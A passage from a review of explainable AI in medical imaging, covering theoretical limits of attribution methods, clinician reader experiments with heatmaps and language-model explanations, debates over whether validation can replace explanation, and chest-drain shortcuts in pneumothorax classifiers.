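Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee that its sensitivity (the chance of detecting a dependence that exists) and specificity (the chance of correctly finding none) add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than chance.

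A model with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. One model's output rises from 0.2 to 0.8 by the halfway point and then stays flat. Another's rises steadily from 0.2 at 0 to 0.8 at 1 and keeps rising beyond that. The input gets an attribution of 0.6 in both models, but a small change to the patient's value affects only the second model's output. A third model's output might start at 0.2, fall, and then rise, passing 0.2 again at exactly 1. Its input gets an attribution of zero even though the output is sensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for every attribution value and every pair of behaviours someone might want to tell apart, there are two models that share that attribution but differ in behaviour.

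This is a worst-case guarantee, and trained models might be easier to interpret. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them medical images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method tested on images was near chance. The team judged individual pixels in the image tests, whereas a radiologist looks at regions, although the theorem also extends to groups of inputs. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because its values don't add up to a difference in output, but Grad-CAM has no guarantee of its own.

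Given this result, clinicians cannot conclude from a positive SHAP value for a kidney measurement that lowering the measurement would lower the risk score, let alone that treating the kidneys would help the patient. Bienefeld and colleagues were concerned about the second inference.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a more severe limit for much simpler functions. When even one group of inputs is correlated, scoring each input separately can fail to represent what the function does. This is a serious concern for images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The paper proposes assigning scores to groups of inputs instead.

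Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model on inputs altered to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a dependence on ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. For the pneumothorax model, a developer could digitally remove the drain from a set of X-rays and compare the scores before and after. The edits would have to look natural, and someone would first have to suspect the drain, which a saliency map could help them do.

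## Experiments in which clinicians were shown explanations

A saliency map could pass every faithfulness test and still fail to improve a diagnosis, because a clinician has to notice what it shows and act on it. Researchers have tested whether explanations improve accuracy by giving clinicians cases with and without them and counting correct answers. A good experiment includes a group that sees the AI's prediction without an explanation. It also includes some wrong predictions, because if the AI is always right, anything that makes clinicians more likely to follow it will look like an improvement.

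### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan met both conditions in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways.

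According to the medical news publication The Hospitalist, the clinicians first assessed two patients without AI to establish a baseline. They then assessed six with AI predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The predictions came from a standard, reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients and from a model the team had deliberately biased for the other three.

The trial's registration, as reproduced on the website Syfrah, lists three versions of the bias. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. A second did this for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third for COPD whenever the team had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diagnoses were standard.

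In one experiment, 231 clinicians were randomly assigned to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see them with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, and a heatmap appeared only when the score was above 50.

Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how much the estimate could be off by chance, ran from 68.3% to 77.8%. The changes from that baseline were:

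| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions and heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions and heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the effect could have been zero. With the standard model, heatmaps added 1.5 points, which is also small compared with the width of the intervals.

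Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it. On these estimates, a model without heatmaps would reduce overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of its patients belonged to the group it misjudged. Most of the drop from biased predictions came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

### Why an obviously wrong heatmap did not help

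The heatmaps made the fault quite visible. To create the pneumonia bias, the team used a model trained to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought such maps were obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

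According to the university, she attributes this to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. With a heatmap, they must realise that the colours mark what influenced the model, not where the disease is. They must then decide that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and disregard a number they have already seen. The accuracy figures do not show which of these steps failed.

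Clinicians could also have found innocent explanations for what they saw, because nothing in the heatmap showed that the model was responding to age. Ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so clinicians could mistake colour over bone for a poorly placed highlight of the lung. And because pneumonia is common in old age, a high score for an 85-year-old would not look absurd.

The researchers who used saliency maps to expose shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors had an easier task than Jabbour's clinicians. The researchers were looking for faults in a model and could compare many images, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient and saw only three biased cases. A saliency map may therefore be enough for a developer to find a shortcut but not for a clinician to correct for it when diagnosing a patient.

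The experiment was a web survey, with no real patients at risk and less time pressure than on a hospital ward. The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and were not specialists in reading images. The team also had to simulate the bias. A real one might be weaker and harder to see, although clinicians might learn to recognise it over months of use. A different display, such as a written warning that the model was responding to bone density, might have worked better than Grad-CAM.

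All three biases also produced false alarms rather than missed diagnoses. Heatmaps appeared only with scores above 50, so a clinician who saw a low score would have had no heatmap to examine. The results therefore do not apply directly to a model that misses a collapsed lung in a patient without a chest drain.

### Good explanations for wrong predictions

A model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong prediction or a poor explanation for a right one. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested these combinations on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

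Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions. They saw the AI's suggested finding, such as pneumonia, either alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. They then rated the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The team chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. It told participants that each condition used a different AI model, but the same classifier made all the predictions.

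A language component wrote the text explanations after the classifier had made its prediction. It had learned from real radiology reports how to describe evidence for a finding, so the explanations sound like a radiologist's but may not describe how the classifier reached its answer.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings measure neither faithfulness nor plausibility. An explanation can be medically correct even when the prediction is wrong, for instance if it accurately describes a shadow in the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease.

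Accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Differences appeared when the team analysed cases with right and wrong suggestions separately.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The worst combination was a wrong suggestion with a medically sound text, which made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants did 6.6 points better with text than with heatmaps. These results fit a general tendency to agree with the AI more when the explanation was text. Participants agreed with 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone, compared with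 an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Explanations helped when their quality matched the correctness of the prediction, with good explanations for correct predictions and poor ones for wrong predictions. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, and the poor explanations helped participants notice the error. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, and highly rated explanations led participants to accept it. When quality and correctness matched, participants did best with both a heatmap and text, scoring 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. When they did not match, heatmaps alone reduced accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

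Making explanations more medically accurate is therefore not always an improvement. If the text improves but the classifier makes as many mistakes as before, more of those mistakes will come with a persuasive explanation. Clinicians need the explanation to look worse when the prediction is wrong. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation might do this by pointing to irrelevant evidence, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study saw explanations like that and did not benefit significantly.

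The two experiments differed in ways that could account for this. Kayser and colleagues asked participants after every case how useful the explanation had been, partly to make them engage with it, and doubled the pay of the top 20%. Their participants also had only one suggested finding to accept or reject, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to weigh a whole medical history and three possible diagnoses. Work in a busy hospital is probably more like Jabbour's experiment in this respect, although neither experiment reproduced clinical work.

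Participants ranked the text-only model first on average, although its explanations misled them most, and the heatmap model last, below the model with no explanation. They estimated that the heatmap model was 17% less accurate than the text model, although the two used the same classifier. The average decision took 36.0 seconds with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with both text and a heatmap.

### Gains when the advice is right

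Several favourable results come from experiments in which the AI was never wrong. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed eight chest X-rays to 223 physicians in the United States and Canada, 106 of them radiologists and 117 in internal or emergency medicine. Every case came with a correct written diagnosis, and half also had arrows marking the area that supported it.

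The analysis covered six of the eight cases. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians. Among the radiologists, the gain was 3.4 points and not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already very accurate. On the most difficult case, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists too.

A senior radiologist had placed the arrows, so the results show what a perfect explanation might do rather than what an attribution method can do. Because the advice was always right, the team counted a physician's diagnosis as accurate whenever it agreed with the advice. The score would therefore rise whether an arrow helped someone see a faint fracture or merely made the advice look authoritative. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that their participants would probably have failed to dismiss wrong advice, as participants in an earlier study with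 the same material often had.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation. The researchers tested only correct advice and warn that a real algorithm's errors could impair performance.

An experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation for a simulated chest X-ray assistant whose advice was sometimes wrong. One was a box around the part of the image that supported the diagnosis. The other was a typical image of the suggested disease from the training data, for comparison with the patient's X-ray. The researchers called the box "local" and the comparison "global", although the comparison also explains a single prediction rather than the model's behaviour as a whole.

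Each physician saw eight cases, six with correct AI advice and two with incorrect advice. Accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was correct than on how it was explained. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was incorrect, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. The difference between explanation types was not significant for incorrect advice, though the experiment included few such cases.

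The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the advice, which they called "reliance without verification". Physicians agreed faster when shown boxes than when shown comparison images, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did not rate boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not show whether either type is better or worse than a plain prediction. Another limitation is that radiologists drew the boxes and chose the comparison images.

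Results from dermatology are more encouraging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that gives explanations resembling a dermatologist's. The system increased trust and confidence among 116 clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*.

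In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas they detected and the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

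*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and a saliency map made with SmoothGrad. The 0.8-point difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

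A small study of rare genetic conditions gives weak evidence that saliency maps could lower unwarranted confidence. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants tried to identify syndromes from photographs of faces, then looked again with AI support. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with saliency maps and 0.056 without. When it was right, their confidence rose more with the maps. A useful explanation should have both effects, but the standard errors were large, and accuracy followed similar trends in both groups.

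### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can present its reasons as an argument, which in principle gives a doctor more to check than a heatmap does. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more CT or MRI scans. The team randomly assigned them to work without AI or to receive one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model from OpenAI:

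- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a differential diagnosis, which listed the five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each;
- a chain of thought, which set out step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

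Their other results give only limited support for that conclusion. The format changed GPT-4's answers as well as their presentation, so some radiologists received better advice than others. The model was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, its first choice was right in 65%. The advantage of the chain of thought remained after the team adjusted statistically for these differences. But when they looked only at cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the chain of thought had no significant effect. That comparison used fewer cases and left out those where the advice could make the most difference, so it does not rule out a benefit.

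When the advice was wrong, radiologists who saw a chain of thought followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis did so 25.0% of the time when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6% when it was not. The detailed reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting errors than a single diagnosis did. It looked protective only compared with the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists accepted a wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases.

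The radiologists also did not seem to rely much on the quality of the reasoning. When the chain of thought led to the right diagnosis, they accepted the diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and sensibly ignored the faulty reasoning, but in that case the reasoning did not help them judge the answer.

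Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses may have discouraged doctors from thinking of a sixth, because the list can seem complete. Such lists are supposed to encourage doctors to consider alternatives. Citations also had an unintended effect in the experiment described earlier, in which doctors resisted wrong advice far less often when it came with a source. Both formats may persuade doctors partly because they look like good medical practice.

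### How the results compare

The table compares the main experiments. Differences are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians; causes of respiratory failure | Grad-CAM heatmap | 1.5 higher than prediction alone, with the standard model | 2.3 higher than prediction alone, with the biased model; not significant |
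| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students; findings on chest X-rays | Heatmap, text or both | Better explanations raised accuracy | Better explanations lowered accuracy; text alone was 6.2 below heatmaps |
| Gaube and colleagues | 223 physicians; chest X-ray diagnosis | Arrows placed by a radiologist | 5.7 higher for non-radiologists; 3.4 for radiologists, not significant | Not tested |
| Boxes and comparison images | 220 physicians; chest X-ray diagnosis | Box or typical image, chosen by radiologists | 92.8% with boxes, 85.3% with images | 23.6% with boxes, 26.1% with images; not significant |
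| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 dermatologists; melanoma | Dermatologist-like explanation | 2.8 higher over all cases | Part of the same figure |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists; diagnosis from scans | Chain of thought | Followed 91–94% of advice, against 81–90% for a single diagnosis | Followed 30% of advice, against 25–31% for a single diagnosis |

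Explanations tend to make clinicians accept more correct advice but do not reliably make them reject more incorrect advice. Regulators hope for the second effect when they describe explanation as a safeguard.

A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), also found mixed results. It covered 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. In three studies, explanations were particularly likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong.

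The review's count shows that results vary, but it doesn't measure how much explanations help on average. A meta-analysis would estimate this by combining the sizes of the effects and giving more weight to precise studies. A study counted as finding no effect may have been too small to detect one. The review also defined explanation broadly, and only two of its 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

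The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven imaging studies. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Three of those 11 still reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

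An explanation that only increases agreement can still raise average accuracy if the AI is usually right. Suppose an explanation leads clinicians to accept an extra 5% of the AI's correct diagnoses and an extra 5% of its incorrect ones, and that without the explanation they would have diagnosed the second group of patients correctly. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, clinicians gain 45 correct diagnoses and lose five. But if it is right in half the cases of untreated pneumothorax, the gains and losses in that group cancel out. If it is right in fewer than half, the explanation causes more misdiagnoses than it prevents in that group, even though overall accuracy improves. This would not be visible in a manufacturer's reader study unless the results for that group were reported separately.

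There are several possible reasons for the exceptions to this pattern. Explanations can help when they are better for correct predictions than for wrong ones, as in the favourable cases in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. They can also help when clinicians can check them. A physician can look where an arrow points and see the fracture, but may not be able to tell from a coloured patch over a lung what the model found there. Dermatologists may be able to check a stated feature of a mole against the photograph, which might explain part of their gain.

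The effect of an explanation may depend on the clinician's expertise. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, non-radiologists gained more from correct annotations, but people with less expertise may also be less able to reject wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues report two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. In the comparison of boxes with typical images, boxes helped radiologists more when the AI's stated confidence was low and helped the other physicians more when it was high, at least when the advice was correct. A manufacturer that tests an explanation on radiologists therefore cannot assume it will have the same effect in an emergency department.

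### Mechanistic explanations have not been part of these experiments

The experiments described here showed clinicians heatmaps, arrows, boxes, example images and written reasons, but no mechanistic explanations. Grad-CAM uses a network's internal activations, but it shows the clinician only a location. A chain of thought is text that a language model produces along with its answer. It may not accurately describe the computation that led to the answer, and producing it requires no analysis of the model's activations.

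A mechanistic explanation could in principle name the property that clinicians had to infer from the highlighted locations in Jabbour's heatmaps. If researchers had identified a feature in the biased model that responded to signs of age, and had shown that it drove the pneumonia score, the display could have named age instead of colouring the bones. Clinicians would still have to decide whether the prediction was wrong for a given patient, because an 85-year-old can have pneumonia even if the model reached that answer for a bad reason.

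*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about software for staging cancer. One display let them verify individual lesions and so notice local errors, but did not let them evaluate the logic by which the system classified the cancer. They most trusted explanations that followed clinical reasoning, but these also increased their mental workload, so an account of a model's internal logic would need to be short enough to use.

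A trial of mechanistic explanations would also need to test whether clinicians pay attention to the explanations' content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable control. The researchers kept the recommended insulin dose but secretly shuffled the patient's features and their contributions in the explanation. If clinicians did equally well with true and shuffled explanations, the content would not be what helped them. The trial could use the same control, add a group that sees only the prediction, and include enough wrong predictions to measure whether clinicians catch them.

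## Arguments over whether tested performance can replace explanation

If explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch a model's errors, regulators could stop asking for them and demand better test results instead. Several philosophers, doctors and lawyers have argued for roughly this. Their combined case has four premises:

1. A regulator should approve a medical product if there is good evidence that it does more good than harm.
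2. Tests on patients can provide that evidence even if nobody knows how the product works.
3. Current methods of explaining a neural network cannot show whether an individual output is right.
4. Explanations can make users think they understand a model when they don't, and requiring them could keep accurate models off the market.

They conclude that regulators should require evidence of performance but not explanations. Their opponents also want thorough testing, but doubt that it is enough.

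### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London defended the comparison with drugs in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London argues that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, careful testing is a better guide than theory, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models would harm patients.

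London argues that developers should go beyond a high accuracy score by validating a system for a specific task on several datasets, then comparing it with ordinary care in prospective trials. One of London's examples is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been dangerous. The chest-drain model has a similar fault, since it is best at recognising patients whom doctors have already treated. If the model is meant to find untreated patients, London's standard would require testing it on them.

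Amann and colleagues accept that doctors often rely on experience of what works, but think they should still seek an explanation when one is possible and rely on performance alone only when it isn't. Even a well-validated model will make systematic errors in patients unlike those it learned from. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help doctors notice these errors, but not random ones. Jabbour's experiment weakens this argument, because heatmaps that exposed a systematic error did not significantly help clinicians.

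Amann and colleagues also argue from law and patients' rights, expecting explanations to matter for informed consent, device approval and liability. A patient who cares most about avoiding suffering, for example, should know if a system recommends treatments purely to prolong survival. This is a good reason to disclose what a system optimises, but a manufacturer can do that without analysing the model's internal computation. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, go further and argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests at all.

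### Whether an explanation can justify one decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to create justified trust or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient. They want to rely on rigorous validation for this instead. Oakden-Rayner had also worked on the study that exposed the chest-drain problem, so she and her colleagues do not underestimate shortcuts.

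A doctor who sees a highlighted region has to guess whether the model responded to the same feature the doctor sees there. Even a perfect account of how the model reached its output would not show that the output was correct. But Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's behaviour across many cases.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the objection applies mostly to images. A glucose level has meaning on its own, unlike a pixel, so a doctor who learns that glucose drove a prediction can judge whether that is sensible. This is a fair defence of explanations for software that works from patient records. But the objection still applies to images, and most AI devices on the FDA's list are in radiology.

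*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also cites an imaging experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's predictions came with saliency maps. The radiologists were also more likely to overrule wrong predictions. Regulators hope for this benefit, but most of the experiments in the previous section did not find it.

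### False understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues object to explaining a model's outputs with a second, simpler model trained to reproduce them. The two models may reach the same output for different reasons, so users acquire "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the original works. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation. After an accident, such explanations could lead an investigator to the wrong cause, especially if the product combines several opaque models.

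Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to a drug that a doctor prescribes without having read the trials, trusting that experts have. That trust is reasonable only if the experts had good evidence. The paper notes that the FDA had cleared most AI devices by comparing them with products already on sale, usually without requiring clinical trials, and calls for more trials of higher-risk devices. Lunde's later count of devices tested on patient outcomes suggests that the testing meant to replace explanation is often missing.

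The paper makes an exception for decisions about fairness. If a hospital uses software to choose which patients get scarce dialysis machines, Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy so that everyone could see the rules. Babic and Cohen later extended the case to law in general in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*. They argue that current approaches often fail the conditions an explanation should meet before anyone requires it on moral grounds, let alone by law.

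Hatherley and colleagues answer that an explanation can be useful without being strictly true. Scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. If explanations reliably did this, they would provide real understanding of the model. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot be guaranteed to do so for flexible models such as neural networks.

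The objection to using a second model to explain the first is weaker against mechanistic methods, which examine the original network's activations. It still applies in part to sparse autoencoders, because a sparse autoencoder is a second network that only approximates those activations.

### Models that are interpretable by construction

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distrusts second models, but would drop the opaque original too and build models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules. Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, a hospital could use it instead. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor cannot know whether the next patient belongs to the other 10%.

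This is a strong argument against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but it does not rule out narrower claims. For example, "the score rises when a chest drain is visible" could be true and useful without reproducing the rest of the model's behaviour.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and finding and correcting errors in the data. Rudin's evidence is strongest for data of this kind, where each entry has a clear meaning. For images, Rudin acknowledges that deep neural networks brought major gains, but thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Babic and colleagues fear that a general requirement would mean giving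 up deep learning altogether.

A manufacturer could settle the question for a particular product by testing an interpretable model and a black-box model on the same patients. An interpretable X-ray model might still learn to rely on chest drains, but its developers should find this easier to notice than they would in a black-box model.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity as a problem only to the extent that it threatens the practical aims of making models work in new settings and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. In a 2025 review, Blackman and a colleague distinguish cases by who makes the decision. They find the case against opaque software that acts autonomously compelling, but do not extend it to all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

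### How a model differs from a drug

Cinà and colleagues call the drug analogy misguided. They point out that some medical tools already require more understanding than others, and that only specialists may operate X-ray machines because someone must be able to control how the machines fail. This comparison is fairly weak support, since operators need general knowledge of the machine, and a manufacturer could provide similar knowledge about AI through training and warnings. Cinà and colleagues argue more convincingly that a model may become unreliable when its input data change.

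A tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, even if patients respond to it differently, whereas an imaging model's input depends on local equipment and staff. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* (Szabo, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2022) lists differences between scanner manufacturers, scanning methods, patients and the people who label the images. It notes that developers often trained and tested software for outlining the heart on images from one hospital and one make of scanner. An update can also change the model itself, so that the original trial tested a different product from the one in use.

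Medical AI differs from drugs in degree, not in kind. London notes that patients in clinics often differ from those in drug trials, so doctors have to judge whether the results still apply. The usual remedy is to test at more hospitals and to continue testing after sale. Cinà and colleagues support this but note that trials are slow, expensive and quickly outdated. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, and suggest using explanation methods to discard implausible models before a trial.

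### The chest-drain model in a validation study

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* reports a test close to an external validation. The researchers developed a pneumothorax classifier on 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and tested it on other CheXpert images and on images from the separate collection in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found the chest-drain problem. They measured performance by AUC.

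| Pneumothorax cases in the test | Same collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Half with drains, half without | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| All without drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

A validation study that reported only the combined result for treated and untreated cases would show the fall from 0.81 to 0.74, which the manufacturer might reasonably blame on different scanners or patients. Only the separate results show that the gap between treated and untreated cases roughly doubled at the second site. The shortcut was still available there because doctors at that site also treat collapsed lungs with drains.

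A study could also miss the problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* describes a model trained on data in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. When every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did, the model's AUC was 0.995. When only the patients without pneumothorax had drains, it was 0.226, far worse than guessing. The test was deliberately extreme and used only 100 X-rays in total. But a manufacturer that happened to choose hospitals whose patients resembled the first group would report an almost perfect model.

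The researchers then rescaled the model's scores separately for patients with and without drains. The AUC became 0.73 both on the X-rays where drains matched the disease and on those where the pattern was reversed. Rescaling cannot add information about the disease, so the model must already have been detecting some real signs of pneumothorax, which its reliance on drains had obscured. A developer who knew this could try to correct the scoring instead of retraining the network. The researchers worked this out from scores and drain labels, without a mechanistic method. The correction works only if someone records whether each new patient has a drain.

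### What knowledge of the mechanism would add

Someone who knew that the model responded to drains could predict failures that nobody had tested for. They would expect missed cases in emergency departments, where patients have not yet been treated, and false alarms in patients who have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung. They would also expect accuracy to change if a hospital switched to drains that look different on an X-ray. Separate results for pneumothorax patients with and without drains would reveal only the missed cases.

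Knowing the cause of a failure also helps in fixing it. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant difference when the data contained the usual mix of drains, but not when the sexes were balanced for drains. The researchers concluded that the models' reliance on drains caused a large part of the gap. A manufacturer that knew only the results by sex might have collected more X-rays from the group with worse results, which would not have stopped the model relying on drains.

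The best argument for mechanistic work follows from these cases. A test supports claims about conditions similar to those tested, but hospitals, equipment and patients will change, and nobody can test every combination. A reliable account of what the model responds to would help developers identify which changes matter and choose further tests, and would help investigators trace failures. Regulators therefore have a reason to value mechanistic evidence in addition to test results, particularly for devices whose errors can kill.

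London, Ghassemi and colleagues, and Babic and colleagues could accept most of this argument. They object to making explanation a condition of approval or a guide to individual decisions. Babic and colleagues say that researchers may use even approximate explanations to generate hypotheses and improve a system. A developer could use the mechanistic findings to decide what to test, and the clinician would receive a warning about untreated patients without having to see the findings.

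Recent defenders of explanation have not shown that mechanistic methods can do this job. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* calls research on these methods promising, along with clinician training and monitoring after sale, but gives no medical example. A September 2026 editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warns against treating one kind of success as proof of another. An explanation may be faithful to a model without being understandable or benefiting patients, so researchers need to test for all three separately.

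The argument also depends on mechanistic methods finding shortcuts that people would otherwise miss. The radiologist who noticed the chest-drain problem found it from the model's errors alone. A fair trial would give one team a model's activations and weights and another only its errors, then ask both to predict which patients the model will get wrong at a new hospital. If reading the errors worked as well, a manufacturer would have little reason to pay for the mechanistic analysis. Even a successful team could not guarantee that it had found every shortcut, so the new hospital would still have to test the model on its own patients.

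## What mechanistic studies have found inside medical models

Medical imaging models contain features that respond to pacemakers, chest tubes, fluid around the lungs and other things a radiologist would recognise. Researchers have found many of these with sparse autoencoders. They have had less success showing that the features control what a model reports.

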